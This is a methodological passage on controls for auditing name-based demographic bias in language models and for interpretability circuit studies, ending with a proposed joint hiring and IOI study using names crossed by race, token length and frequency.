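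The choice among matched sets can even reverse a result. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues, 2019) used data on how accurately listeners recognised each of 1,081 spoken words in a noisy recording. The researchers could make the same property appear to help or hinder recognition by picking different sets of 50 words matched on other properties. They looked at the accuracy scores while choosing, which a careful researcher would avoid. But matched sets chosen at random also often missed effects present in the full list. Regression on a sample of words detected such effects more reliably.

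An auditor can use two lists of names. A crossed set shows whether the gap remains when frequency and token length are equal across groups. A larger random sample, analysed by regression with frequency as a continuous variable, shows whether the result also holds for ordinary names. If the results conflict, the crossed names may be unrepresentative or the regression may have the wrong form, and the auditor should report both estimates.

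### Controls for audits

Auditors need reruns to measure the noise floor, even at temperature 0. Morla and colleagues sent a model on their own machine the same request three times at temperature 0 and got two different decisions. They recommend running 36 profiles three times each rather than 50 profiles twice, because a third run gives a better estimate of the noise. The two designs need about the same number of calls (108 and 100 per condition), and both would detect a shift of half the noise's standard deviation 97% of the time.

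A placebo swap measures how much a model reacts to harmless changes in the text, which reruns can't show. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence. In later tests, each paraphrase changed about the same fraction of tokens as the edit under study. When they reanalysed an earlier medical audit with this baseline, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect significantly larger than that of paraphrasing.

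A model can still be biased if a gender swap changes its decisions about as often as a paraphrase does. Suppose that in 100 cases a gender swap changes 15 decisions, 12 against women and 3 in their favour, while a paraphrase changes 14, with 7 in each direction. The rates are almost the same, but women lose a net nine decisions from the gender swap. An auditor should compare the direction of the changes as well as their number. Yang and colleagues used regression to do this on a test of guessing people's occupations from their biographies, and found a clear gender bias.

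For a name audit, the best placebo is probably another name of the same group, frequency and token length. In their rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran similarly gave applications names from a single group, divided these into invented groups, and ran the usual analysis, so any gap had to be a false alarm. For labels that state race outright, *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) used the neutral word "standing" as the placebo. Across five models, inserting "Black" raised the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) by 0.102 and "White" raised it by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008.

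Random words are a weaker placebo because they may not make sense where a name should be. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each swap with 20 substitutions of random words that have the same token length. Its scoring is also flawed. A case counts if the swap changes the decision and at least one of the 20 random substitutions does not. The swap passes if more than 55% of cases count. A swap that changed 30% of decisions could therefore never pass, even if random words changed none, while one that changed 60% could pass even if random words changed just as many.

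An auditor can test an analysis by planting a known effect in the data and checking that the analysis detects it. The planted effect should be the size of the smallest difference that would matter, because an analysis that recovers large disparities, as Vohra and Ravikiran's did, may still miss small ones. The auditor should also plant a confound, for example by subtracting 0.1 from the score of every two-token name, and check that the analysis reports an effect of token length and no additional effect of race.

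If a prompt contains several applicants, the auditor has to balance their positions. Vohra and Ravikiran used Graeco-Latin squares, which balance two features at once. In the example here, 1 is the strongest application and 4 the weakest.

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
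| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the four prompts, each group appears once in each position and once with each strength of application. An advantage for the first position therefore helps all groups equally. The balance disappears if the auditor analyses only some of the prompts, so the auditor needs to check the balance of any subset separately.

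Finally, an audit needs a second cue, such as an explicit statement of race, because Tonneau and colleagues found that an audit's result can depend on the cue. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had models rate how urgently emergency patients needed care. They drew each replacement name from the patient's own racial group so that a gender swap wouldn't also change race. When they changed both the name and the stated gender, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 1.34 times as often. When they changed only the stated gender, the ratio was still 1.57 for DeepSeek but exactly 1 for Gemini, so an audit without names would have missed Gemini's bias.

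### Controls for circuit studies

A circuit study should report its results separately for each kind of name, because averages can hide failures. If the model makes enough errors on a kind of name, the study should also report how often the circuit agrees with the model separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

Circuit researchers should also hold out some names. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication needs new but comparable items, since the original result may depend on quirks of the original items. For circuit studies, this means finding the circuit with half the names in each cell and testing it with the other half. Splitting the list by pairs of names isn't enough, because Mary could then appear with John in one half and with Tom in the other.

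Changing only the names, such as Mary, John, John to Alice, Bob, Bob, is the closest equivalent of a placebo swap. Heimersheim and Nanda list it as a way to find where a model represents the names themselves, but it can also measure how interchangeable the names are. If replacing common names with rare ones changes the full model's logit difference, a circuit for the task should reproduce that change.

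Replacement names from the same cell as the original suit the search for a circuit, because the swap then changes little besides identity. To confirm the circuit, the researcher should draw replacements from every cell, so that ablation also removes what names in the same cell have in common.

Researchers have tried most of the audit controls on recent models, but few of the controls for circuits.

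| Control | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|
| Reruns | Many recent models, including those of Morla and colleagues |
| Placebo names from the same group | Five models from 2026, in rankings only (Vohra and Ravikiran) |
| Planted group effects, balanced positions | The same five models |
| Planted token-length effects | Apparently nowhere |
| Second cue | GPT-5.2 and two small open models (Tonneau and colleagues) |
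| Names crossed by group and token length | BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 (An and Rudinger), without frequency |
| Circuit results for each kind of name | Apparently nowhere |
| Circuit tested only on held-out names | Apparently nowhere |
| Separate agreement on errors | GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B |
| Swaps that change only the names, in IOI | GPT-2 small |

### A proposal for a shared study

A single set of names could serve both fields. The following study is a proposal, and nobody seems to have run one like it.

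The model has to be open so that researchers can see its activations. OLMo 2 7B would be a reasonable first choice because its training text is public, so researchers can count how often each name appears. However, it never classified a user as Black from a name when Tonneau and colleagues asked, so it might show no racial gap to explain. Llama 3.1 8B would be a useful second model, though researchers would have to estimate how often names appear in its training text.

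The study would use Black and White women's names, because token length differs more by race among women's names than among men's. Crossing race, token length (one or two tokens) and two frequency bands gives eight cells, so twenty names per cell would make 160. Frequent names tend to be one token and rare names several, so both bands have to lie in the frequency range where one-token and two-token names both occur. If a cell still has only 12 suitable names, the researchers should use all 12 and report the wider interval.

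For the hiring task, the researchers would select 50 résumés on which the model is unsure without a name and combine each with all 160 names, giving 8,000 prompts, or 4,000 for each race. Each prompt asks whether to interview the applicant, and the outcome is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". With the earlier values of *s* and *e*, the standard error is about 0.027 for the overall racial gap and twice that within one combination of token length and frequency. The researchers would add placebo swaps within cells, a planted token-length effect, and a version of each prompt that states the applicant's race.

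They would also run a random sample of ordinary names on the same résumés. Suppose Black names score 0.20 lower in that sample but only 0.04 lower in the crossed set, with an interval for the gap of about −0.01 to 0.09. Then frequency and token length, or something closely tied to them, would probably explain most of the 0.20 gap.

The IOI task would use the same names, with both names in a sentence from the same cell. The researchers would use ten of the frequent one-token White names, which are similar to those already used in such studies, to find a circuit. They would test it first on the other ten names in that cell and then on held-out names in the other seven cells. A drop in performance on the first test would mean that the circuit depends on particular names. Any further drop in the other cells would mean that it depends on the kind of name. For two-token names, the method has to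 treat each name as a single span, and the replacement names must also have two tokens.

| Feature | Hiring result that would count for it | IOI result that would count for it |
|---|---|---|
| Token length | One-token and two-token names of the same race and frequency get different scores | The circuit matches the model less well on two-token names of the same race and frequency |
| Frequency | Scores change with frequency among names of the same race and token length | The circuit matches the model less well on rarer names of the same race and token length |
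| Class | Within each race, scores rise or fall with the class that raters infer | Agreement changes with rated class, which would be surprising and might point to an unmeasured feature |
| Famous bearers | The gap changes when the researchers put the excluded names back | The model's errors, or the circuit's, cluster on those names |
| Race | The gap remains in every combination of token length and frequency, and appears when the prompt states race | Agreement differs between Black and White names of the same token length and frequency |

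A lack of statistical significance alone wouldn't count against any of these. For hiring, the researchers should choose a margin in advance, such as 0.1, and require an equivalence test to exclude effects of that size. For IOI, agreement in the new cell should be within a few percentage points of agreement on held-out names from the original cell, measured separately for right and wrong answers. If agreement falls, the researchers should look for a new circuit in that cell and compare it with the original. They would also need to compare circuits from two halves of the same cell, since even those won't match perfectly.

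Using the same names in the hiring and IOI tasks would help explain a penalty as well as detect it. If two-token names scored lower in hiring and the model also made more IOI errors with them, it might be representing split names poorly in general. If the model handled them well in IOI, the lower hiring scores would more likely come from what it associates with those names. Fixing the tokenizer might help in the first case but would probably do little in the second.
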